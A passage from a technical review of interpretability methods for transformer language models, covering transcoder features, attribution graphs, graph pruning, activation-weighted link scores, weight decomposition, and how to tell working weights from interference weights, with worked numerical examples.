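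They also distinguish their alternatives from backups, because they think the alternatives are already active in normal runs. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist, since running a circuit with all other edges set to zero only shows what it can do alone. Path patching has a similar problem. If a model's output is set by the majority vote of identical components, any majority of them passes as a complete explanation.

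The same component may work differently from one prompt to another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that a name mover keeps its general role across sentence templates while carrying entirely different internal signals. Circuits found on different prompts can therefore contain the same heads but pass different signals between them.

### Selecting by weights or by interventions

The methods differ in how much computation they need and in what a positive result means. The run counts in the table are for one batch of prompts in GPT-2 small.

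| Method | Model runs | Depends on the prompts? | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | None | No | The reader can receive a strong signal from the writer |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | Yes | A small change in the signal would affect the output |
| ACDC | Up to 32,923 forward | Yes | Replacing the signal affects the output, given the edges already removed |
| Path patching | At least one patched run per hypothesis | Yes | The chosen paths are enough to preserve the behaviour |

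Analysing the weights is a better starting point when nobody knows which behaviour to test, because a search by intervention needs prompts and a measure of success. It can also find connections that interventions miss because of redundancy, such as those from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

For a known behaviour, interventions provide the stronger evidence. EAP needs so little compute that it can score every edge, and direct patching can then check the edges that matter to the conclusion. Repeating the search with other prompts, random seeds and replacement values shows which edges are stable. Removing the stable edges both individually and in groups guards against the failure seen with the three-edge core.

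Activation patching cannot show whether a component produces a signal or merely passes it on. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing two versions of a model, one trained further to follow instructions. It copies the weights of a single head or neuron from the further-trained version into the original, then measures how much of the further-trained version's internal response to instructions the edited model reproduces on the same input. Components in early layers appeared to be the source of this response, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed it. The method requires two models with the same architecture, so it locates only what the further training changed, not everything the behaviour depends on.

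## Using learned features as the endpoints

A virtual weight between two neurons or two heads is exact, but it is hard to interpret if each has several unrelated functions. Many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Suppose one neuron responds to French text and to chemical formulas, and a later one to legal terms and to baseball. A virtual weight of 2 between them could reflect any of the four connections between these concepts. Attention heads have the same problem on a larger scale. Superposition is a likely cause, since a model with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over several neurons.

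Researchers therefore train a second network to find features, units that each stand for one concept, and compute virtual weights between those.

### Replacing neurons with transcoder features

The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. These features describe the model's state at one point, but not what an MLP layer does to that state. To link a feature before an MLP layer to one after it, a researcher has to differentiate through the layer's neurons, and the result depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one text. That result does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

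A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. For an MLP input x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the activations z, so that only a few features are active at once. Row i of W_enc is feature i's encoder vector, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction it writes. A transcoder has the same form as an ordinary MLP layer, but with far more units.

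Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the transcoder features were no less interpretable.

### Feature-to-feature virtual weights

When feature i has activation z_i, it adds z_i f_dec(i) to the residual stream, where f_dec(i) is its decoder vector. A later feature j takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector f_enc(j). Because the stream is a sum, feature j's input contains the term

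z_i (f_dec(i) · f_enc(j)).

The dot product is the virtual weight V_ij. It is an entry of W_enc W_dec, just as the neuron-to-neuron weights are entries of W_I W_O, and it doesn't depend on the text. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the same formula for transcoders that keep only the k largest activations, where it holds for the features selected on a given input.

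A path can also start at the tokens. W_Eᵀ f_enc(j) contains one number for each token in the vocabulary, the amount that token's embedding directly adds to feature j's input. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of surnames.

If feature i is active at position s, an attention head can carry its output to position t. The contribution to feature j there is

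A_ts z_i (f_enc(j)ᵀ W_OV f_dec(i)).

The expression in brackets is again a fixed virtual weight, but the text now determines two factors, the activation and the share of attention. A route through several heads has one OV circuit for each head.

Using features as endpoints greatly increases the number of pairs. With eight features for every neuron, GPT-2 small would have 24,576 features per layer and 4.0 × 10¹⁰ pairs of features in different layers, 64 times the number of neuron pairs. Each pair also has a separate weight for every route through the heads in between. Even in the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

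### From a fixed weight to an edge on one prompt

Most features are inactive on any given text, so it is much easier to study one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied individual prompts in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average.

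They used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in layer l still reads the stream at that layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of layer l and of each later layer. The virtual weight from feature i in layer l to feature j in layer n adds up the decoder vectors that take effect before j reads:

V_ij = (Σ_{l ≤ m < n} f_dec(i, m)) · f_enc(j).

For a feature in layer 2 and a reader in layer 5, the sum includes the decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and 4.

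Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. Models often amplify a signal over several layers, and per-layer transcoders produce a similar feature at each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits a real part of the computation.

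Replacing every MLP layer of the research model with the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. To match the model exactly on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, and add the difference between each MLP layer's true output and its reconstruction as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs.

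Every link between features is now linear, so the edge from source s to target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s w_st,

where a_s is the source's activation. The factor w_st adds up all paths from s to t through residual connections and the OV circuits of heads, each multiplied by the frozen attention along it. This is path expansion again, with features at the ends instead of tokens and logits. Ameisen and colleagues also call w_st a virtual weight, but it changes with the prompt because it includes attention. Only its direct part, V, is fixed, and that part exists only when both features are at the same position.

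Suppose the virtual weight between two features at the same position is V = 0.5. A head between them gives that position 25% of its attention, and the weight through its OV circuit is 2. The total weight is then w = 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so a source activation of 3 gives an edge of 3. On a prompt where the head attends only to other positions, the same activation gives an edge of 1.5.

One backward pass from a target, with all derivatives through the nonlinear parts blocked, gives w for every source without listing the paths. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have reimplemented the method, with software for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

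The resulting attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder may reach the same output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features from the original model on 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement is expected by construction, since a direct edge is almost certain to hold when attention is frozen. The informative tests are of indirect effects, and the graph's estimates of these were less reliable. When the researchers perturbed both the original and the replacement model, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

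### Pruning an attribution graph

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it according to how much each node influences the logits, directly or through other nodes:

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value and divide by the total entering the same target, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1.
2. Put the shares in a matrix S and compute B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I, which adds up the strengths of paths of all lengths.
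3. Calculate each node's influence on the logits, weighted by their probabilities, and keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the total.
4. Score each remaining edge by its share times its target's influence, and keep the top edges that together hold about 98%.

Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. F receives 4 from feature M and 1 from feature N, while G receives input only from N. F's influence on the logit is then 0.75, and G's is 0.25. M's influence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and N's is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.4. N ranks above G, although it has no direct edge to the logit.

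The percentages are not shares of the logit. In this example the influences add up to 2 because M's influence passes through F and counts for both. Taking absolute values also treats inhibition and excitation alike.

The default thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. To measure the loss, Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still explains, with both error nodes and pruned nodes counted as unexplained. For one acronym prompt, the node threshold had these effects:

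| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are chosen for convenience. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) first keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then keeps the nodes that account for 80% of node influence and the edges that account for 95% of edge influence.

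### Reweighting by joint activity

The fixed weights V apply to every prompt, unlike an attribution graph, which explains only one. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the weights of cross-layer transcoders to map concepts in vision transformers without computing attributions over a large dataset.

In language models, however, the largest fixed weights are often uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes names of games and found that many of its strongest links led to unrelated concepts. They attribute this to interference between features that share the stream. In a sample of 1,000 features, a substantial proportion of even the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

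They propose two corrections, both of which multiply V_ij by a statistic of the activations a_i of the source and a_j of the target. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)],

where E is the average over all tokens and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

Suppose V is 0.5, the target is active on 5% of tokens, always with an activation of 4, and the source has an activation of 2 on those tokens. ERA is 0.5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.05 and TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the target were ten times rarer, ERA would fall to 0.005 but TWERA would stay at 1. ERA measures how much a link contributes across the whole corpus, and TWERA measures how much it contributes when the target is active. A link with V = 5 between features that are never active together scores zero on both.

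Sorting the game feature's links by TWERA brought many more related concepts to the top. But some links with tiny virtual weights also scored highly, so the ranking depended heavily on the activation statistics and less on the weights. Both measures also miss inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their link scores zero even if it is important. Neither includes paths through attention heads. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats both measures as proxies for a weight's effect on the model's output.

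Restricting the analysis to a narrow task can make the raw weights readable without correction. Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the 2,931 features that were prominent on these sums. Most of the links between these features made sense. Features for one of the numbers feed "lookup table" features, which feed features for the sum. For example, a lookup table feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5.

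The lookup step is needed because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from features for the separate numbers. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on both of the first two sums must also be active on at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5.

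### Describing features from weights alone

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it and asking a language model what they have in common. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to derive the label from the weights. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers from first to last:

1. Compute the feature's virtual weights from every token and to every logit, and keep the extreme values. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
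2. Find features in earlier layers whose virtual weights to this one exceed 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens in their descriptions to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself and keep the tokens that activate the feature.

The method needs neither a corpus nor a separate language model to write the label, though its third step does run the model being analysed. It produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. When a language model judged the descriptions, they were generally at least as clear as those based on activating texts. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature responds only to what the description mentions. One would expect this from a method that misses responses to context.

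The third step is essential, as a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows. The feature activates on forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". Golimblevskaia and colleagues call these tokens "essentially random", and none of them activated the feature. An attribution graph for "The team completed all" explained the feature better. The embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 to it, and a feature in layer 18 contributed 8.03. The layer-18 feature received 60.67 from the embedding of "all", and its largest direct weights came from "All", "all" and "ALL". The weight between the two features was also extreme, so the second step of WeightLens could recover the connection to "all" that was missing from the layer-20 feature's largest token weights.

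Validation can also discard words that correctly describe a feature. One feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that uses a plotting library, and an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" is strongly linked to it. Those words did not activate the layer 3 feature on their own, so WeightLens dropped them and kept "receptor", which activates the feature but is only part of what it responds to.

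For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which traces contributions through attention heads on sampled texts. One feature in layer 12 activated on words with no obvious connection, but the tokens that contributed through attention showed that the words all referred to something already mentioned or marked as definite, for example by "this" or "the former". This method does need a corpus. Recording activations on 24 million tokens took five hours on one data-centre graphics card, and analysing 1,000 features took another eight.

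### Features that match single neurons

A virtual weight between two transcoder features describes the original model only if the features correspond to something in it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the models' own neurons. Many features had encoder and decoder vectors that were both close to those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In most of the models, these "neuron features" were a small fraction of the features but made up about half of all feature activations in late layers. In early layers they were usually rare.

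The neuron features were also far more reproducible. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of other features. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. If two features disappear when the transcoder is retrained, a large virtual weight between them is weak evidence about the model.

Neurons also worked well as a replacement for the MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear correction to their combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not train a correction, had found neurons worse on all their measures. Without the correction, neurons also did badly in Shabalin and Piotrowski's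 tests on Gemma 3 4B.

Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did. Neurons are also polysemantic at moderate activations, and only their strongest activations are as interpretable as those of transcoder features. For late layers and strong activations, neuron-to-neuron weights may still be more readable than researchers assumed when they moved to transcoders.

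### Splitting the weight matrices themselves

Parameter decomposition finds endpoints inside the model's own matrices, including those of attention heads. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, approximate what a matrix W does to an input x by

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c.

Component c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and its gate g_c is 1 on tokens where the component is active and 0 elsewhere. A sparse encoder sets the gates from the residual stream. Training requires the components to reproduce W's output and the encoder's features to reproduce the stream, which ties each component to one feature. A transcoder is a special case in which a single vector determines both whether a unit is active and how strongly. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the components add up to W after it worsened results for transcoders.

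They score the link from component 1 to a later component 2 by

E[g₂ g₁ (v₁ · x)] × (u₁ · v₂).

The second factor is a virtual weight, and the first is the average signal that component 1 carries while component 2 is active. The product has the same form as ERA, with components in place of features. Unlike a feature activation, v₁ · x can be negative, so a link that raises its target on some texts and lowers it on others can average to zero.

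Cao and colleagues tested their decomposition method on one matrix in each of three models. A language model saw five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right in 68% of cases for GPT-2 small, 62% for Gemma-2-2B and 57% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% by chance. With the earlier decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was right in 37%, 20% and 22% of cases. With transcoders, the figures were 54%, 29% and 60%, so the new method's advantage over them depends on the matrix.

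Editing was less precise. When Cao and colleagues deleted the components most relevant to a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, only about 5% of the total change in feature activations fell on that feature, although the change was 6.7 times as concentrated there as after a random deletion.

They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and traced the indirect object circuit on one prompt. Two components, one in a duplicate-token head and one in an induction head, were among the strongest inputs to the values of inhibition head 8.6. Deleting one query component and one key component of that head largely removed its attention to the repeated name, which is good evidence for the pair's role on that prompt. Some components were broader than the circuit requires, such as one for any token after a name rather than just the token after "John".

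### The cost of each kind of endpoint

Every alternative to the model's own parts requires training and introduces an approximation:

| Endpoints | Extra training | Approximation | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and heads | None | None if all are kept | Expandable through QK circuits |
| Per-layer transcoder features | One transcoder per layer | Error at each MLP layer | Frozen in attribution graphs |
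| Cross-layer transcoder features | One large joint transcoder | Error at each MLP layer, and steps may be merged | Frozen in attribution graphs |
| Weight components | One decomposition per matrix | Error at each matrix | Query and key matrices included |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. They estimate 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model. Their largest transcoders had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% in the research model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

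The errors are worst on text unlike the training corpus. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why Claude refused. Reweighting links by joint activity adds a second dependence on a corpus, because a link that matters only in rare texts may never appear in the sample.

Freezing attention can remove the main step of an explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". A K-composition product reveals this kind of match even in a two-layer model.

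Features can also be the endpoints for attention scores. If feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side both write directly to the stream that the head reads, their term in the score is a_i a_j f_dec(i)ᵀ W_QK f_dec(j). With 88 active features at each position, a single score would have more than 7,700 such terms, not counting routes through earlier heads. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads, so examining one head's terms could miss the mechanism.

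## Telling working weights from interference

Even a perfect set of features would not make every virtual weight meaningful. The features would still interact through a residual stream with far fewer coordinates than there are features, so training cannot set all the weights between them independently. Some weights end up with values that do nothing useful or make the predictions worse. These are interference weights, and the only reliable way to identify them is to measure how each weight affects the model's output.

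### Why virtual weights overlap

Suppose a model needs n separate connections, each from one feature to its own reader. The ideal virtual weight matrix is the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. If the residual stream has d coordinates, the actual matrix has rank at most d, so when n is larger than d, some of its entries must differ from the identity matrix's.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review how large the errors must be. Suppose each reader reads along the direction in which its feature writes, and all these directions have length 1. The virtual weight matrix G then has ones on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Its eigenvalues add up to n and at most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. For this kind of matrix, that sum equals the sum of all squared entries. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal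 gives

Σ_{i≠j} G_ij² ≥ n(n − d)/d.

Three features in two dimensions show what this means. The best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, which gives the matrix

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1** | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| **Reader 2** | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| **Reader 3** | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The squares of the six overlaps add up to 1.5, which is the minimum. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 4, the readers receive 4, −2 and −2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the output matches the features exactly. But if all three features are active with the same value, their directions cancel and the readers all receive 0.

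With 4,096 features in 256 coordinates, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least 61,440, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.06. Readers that use other directions and strengths can reduce the total squared error to 3,840, but no further. A matrix of zeros would have an error of 4,096, so the stream would be almost useless if all the features were active at once. It works because few features are active at any moment and nonlinear functions can remove small errors.

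A single active feature disturbs the readers of the features it overlaps with. But two features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference if they point in opposite directions, because a ReLU then removes the negative signal that the active one produces in the other's reader. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found that some sparse autoencoders selectively reduce overlap among features that are active together. If language models do the same, many of the largest remaining overlaps should be between features that rarely occur together. A virtual weight could then be large either because two features are related or because they are unrelated.

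### A toy model with known connections

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough that the right connections are known. They use the term *weight superposition* for the overlap between weights that results when features share dimensions. They describe their results as preliminary.

Their first network squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

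x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The virtual weight matrix is WᵀW, and the ideal one is the identity, so nonzero weights off the diagonal are interference. Two copies of the model were trained with different random seeds and compared weight by weight. The diagonal weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the diagonals agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still differed. Agreement between training runs is therefore one sign of a working weight. In a language model, however, a researcher would first have to match the features of the two runs.

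Size alone separates most working weights from interference in this network, so Olah and colleagues also built one where the two are harder to tell apart. The second network has to learn y = ReLU(Ax + v), with 128 inputs and 128 outputs connected through 16 dimensions. Only about 205 of the 16,384 entries of A are nonzero. Some interference weights in the second network are as large as working ones, as also seems true in language models.

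Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first treats each observed weight as the sum of an ideal weight and some noise. The second classifies whole weights by how much removing them changes the loss. If the ideal weight is 0.6 and the observed weight is 0.8, then 0.2 of the weight is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight is a working weight, because removing it would set it to zero, which is further from the ideal than 0.8 is.

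The second definition is easier to test, but a network with n features can need n² removals, each measured on a lot of data. Olah and colleagues therefore checked four measures that need less computation against it: the size of the weight, how often both ends are active together, and the two measures from the previous section that multiply a weight by activation statistics (ERA and TWERA). They counted a weight as working if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many working weights they found. Judging by benefit is sensible, because missing a weight that hardly matters does little harm.

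They also warn against assuming that a small network's weights are sums of the weights in a larger, cleaner network. Suppose two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding the two weights from the larger network would give 4. Methods from compressed sensing, which recover a long list of numbers from a few sums, may therefore not work on weights.

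Interference weights are still part of the model, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

### Six families of weights in a one-layer model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, applies the second definition to a trained transformer. The model has a stream of 256 coordinates and one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its inputs can be up to 1,024 tokens long. It has no biases or normalisation.

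The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back its error at each token, so the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions. They treated each position as another kind of input, which gives 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 inputs. Every virtual weight then belongs to one of six families:

| Family | Calculation | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
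| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Attention scores (QK) | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| Input to logit through a head (OV) | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Input to feature through a head (OV) | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| **Total** | | **331,350,016** |

That is roughly 115 times the number of parameters in the original model.

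### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

Let p be the predicted probabilities of the next token, and let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits. Effectiveness is half the variance of a under these probabilities, averaged over text:

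effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)], with Var_p(a) = Σ_k p_k a_k² − (Σ_k p_k a_k)².

This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The variance is appropriate because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

The formula becomes simpler for a weight w that ends at a single logit j. If the source has activation s, the weight adds sw to that logit and nothing to the others. The variance is then p_j(sw)² − (p_j sw)², so

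effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)].

A weight's effectiveness depends on the token's probability as well as the weight's size, so a large weight to an implausible token has almost no effect. For example, if a weight adds 1 to a token's logit, its effectiveness is 0.125 when the token has a probability of 0.5, and about 2,500 times smaller when the probability is 0.0001.

Helpfulness also has an exact formula for these weights. The loss for the correct token t is log Z − z_t, where z_t is that token's logit and Z = Σ_k e^{z_k}. Removing the weight lowers logit j by sw and multiplies Z by

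r = 1 − p_j + p_j e^{−sw} = 1 − p_j(1 − e^{−sw}).

If j is not the correct token, the loss changes by log r. If j is the correct token, its own logit also falls, so the loss changes by log r + sw. Averaging over text gives

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^{−sw})) + sw · 1(j = t)],

where 1(j = t) is 1 when j is the correct token and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the weight adds 1 to a token's logit, raising its probability to 0.2. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when the token is wrong and raises it by 0.865 when the token is right, so the weight helps on average if the token is right more than 13.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out whether one helps overall.

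The two measures are closely related. When sw is small, expanding the logarithm gives

helpfulness ≈ w E[s(1(j = t) − p_j)] + effectiveness.

The first term is −w times the derivative of the loss with respect to w. If training could adjust this weight alone, it would bring the derivative to zero, and the weight would be exactly as helpful as it is effective. So if a weight is harmful, either training could not adjust it alone or training had not finished. This model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the harm may come from incomplete training.

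Weights that end inside the model take more work to assess. For a weight into a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without that weight, then apply the feature's effects on the logits. This detects weights that keep a feature switched off, which ERA and TWERA miss. For an attention score, they calculate how removing the weight would shift attention between positions. The shift has no effect if all the positions contribute the same information.

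They calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights from 537 million tokens of text. One pass is enough for weights to the logits, because the average in the formula does not contain w. Helpfulness takes too much computation to calculate for every weight, so they used samples and up to a billion tokens.

### Reading individual units

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" ends with the tokens "IN" and "E". When the model predicts the final "E", that token doesn't score highest on any of the three routes to the output. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct route, "ely" through the attention heads and "ATION" through the MLP. The model still predicts "E" correctly because it scores fairly well on all three.

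The largest weight from "IN" is the one to "utions" mentioned earlier. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, 1(j = t) is always zero in the formula for helpfulness and log r is always negative, so the weight always does harm. But the harm is small, as the weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

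No obvious threshold separates the good weights from the rest. The typical weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, while the typical effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness varies smoothly over ten orders of magnitude.

A feature's largest weights are sometimes also its most effective. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin many Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

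A feature for the ends of French and other European words is a less clear case. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but other harmful weights remain among the most effective, so effectiveness alone doesn't show whether a weight helps or harms.

A third feature shows how reading one family of weights alone can mislead. It activates on line breaks in program code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. The position weights hardly matter, because a second set that arrives through attention cancels them almost exactly. The signal that activates the feature comes from earlier code tokens, also through attention. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this signal. The negative weights, which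 were among the most effective and helpful, stop the feature from activating on the other whitespace.

### Removing the ineffective weights

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights barely affected the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. At the top, all were helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

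They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.07 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse. These results are strong evidence that most of the expansion is unnecessary and that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is necessary. But even with 85% of its weights removed, the expanded model has 17 times as many parameters as the original. Removing 99% leaves about as many parameters as the original, but performance was much worse.

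A better measure would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. A rule that never discards a helpful weight would therefore have to keep almost half of the weights, or more than 150 million.

However, Turner and colleagues estimate that just 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, and 13.6% provide 99%. The total help in the sample was about 13 times the total harm. Keeping 2.43% would leave about 8 million weights, less than three times the size of the original model. That would be a reasonable size if those weights were easy to interpret.

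The 2.43% figure is less certain than the pruning results. It depends on only about 190 sampled weights, and it adds up effects measured one weight at a time. Two weights that have the same effect can each look unimportant until both are removed. Nobody has yet built the model with 8 million weights and measured its loss.

### The choice of units

The expansion could also be large because tokens and features are the wrong units. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens that end words and 100 that begin them, and the model has learned that a beginning follows an ending. This rule needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights between tokens, all of them helpful. With one unit for endings and one for beginnings, it needs only 201 weights, with 100 into the first unit, one between the two units and 100 out of the second. Pruning cannot turn the first description into the second because it only removes weights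 and does not create new units.

Turner and colleagues think this is the most promising way forward, and suggest that languages or parts of speech might be better units than single tokens. Their two measures could help compare the alternatives, because with better units a larger share of the weights would be safe to discard. Some of the transcoder's features also have several meanings, and each of the four heads probably does several jobs.

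Poor features cannot explain all of the interference, though. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens, whose meanings are known exactly, so the example does not depend on transcoders.

In larger models, the main obstacle is the number of weights. A transcoder with 10 million features has about 10¹⁴ possible feature pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that a complete account may eventually need billions of features. Effectiveness and helpfulness remain practical to compute for weights that end at the logits. For other weights, researchers still need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, which Turner and colleagues found to be quite similar to effectiveness. Olah and colleagues propose testing these substitutes by measuring the true effect of a small number of weights in a large model. This seems feasible and would show whether the pattern in the one-layer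 model also holds in a larger one.

### Learning which weights to keep

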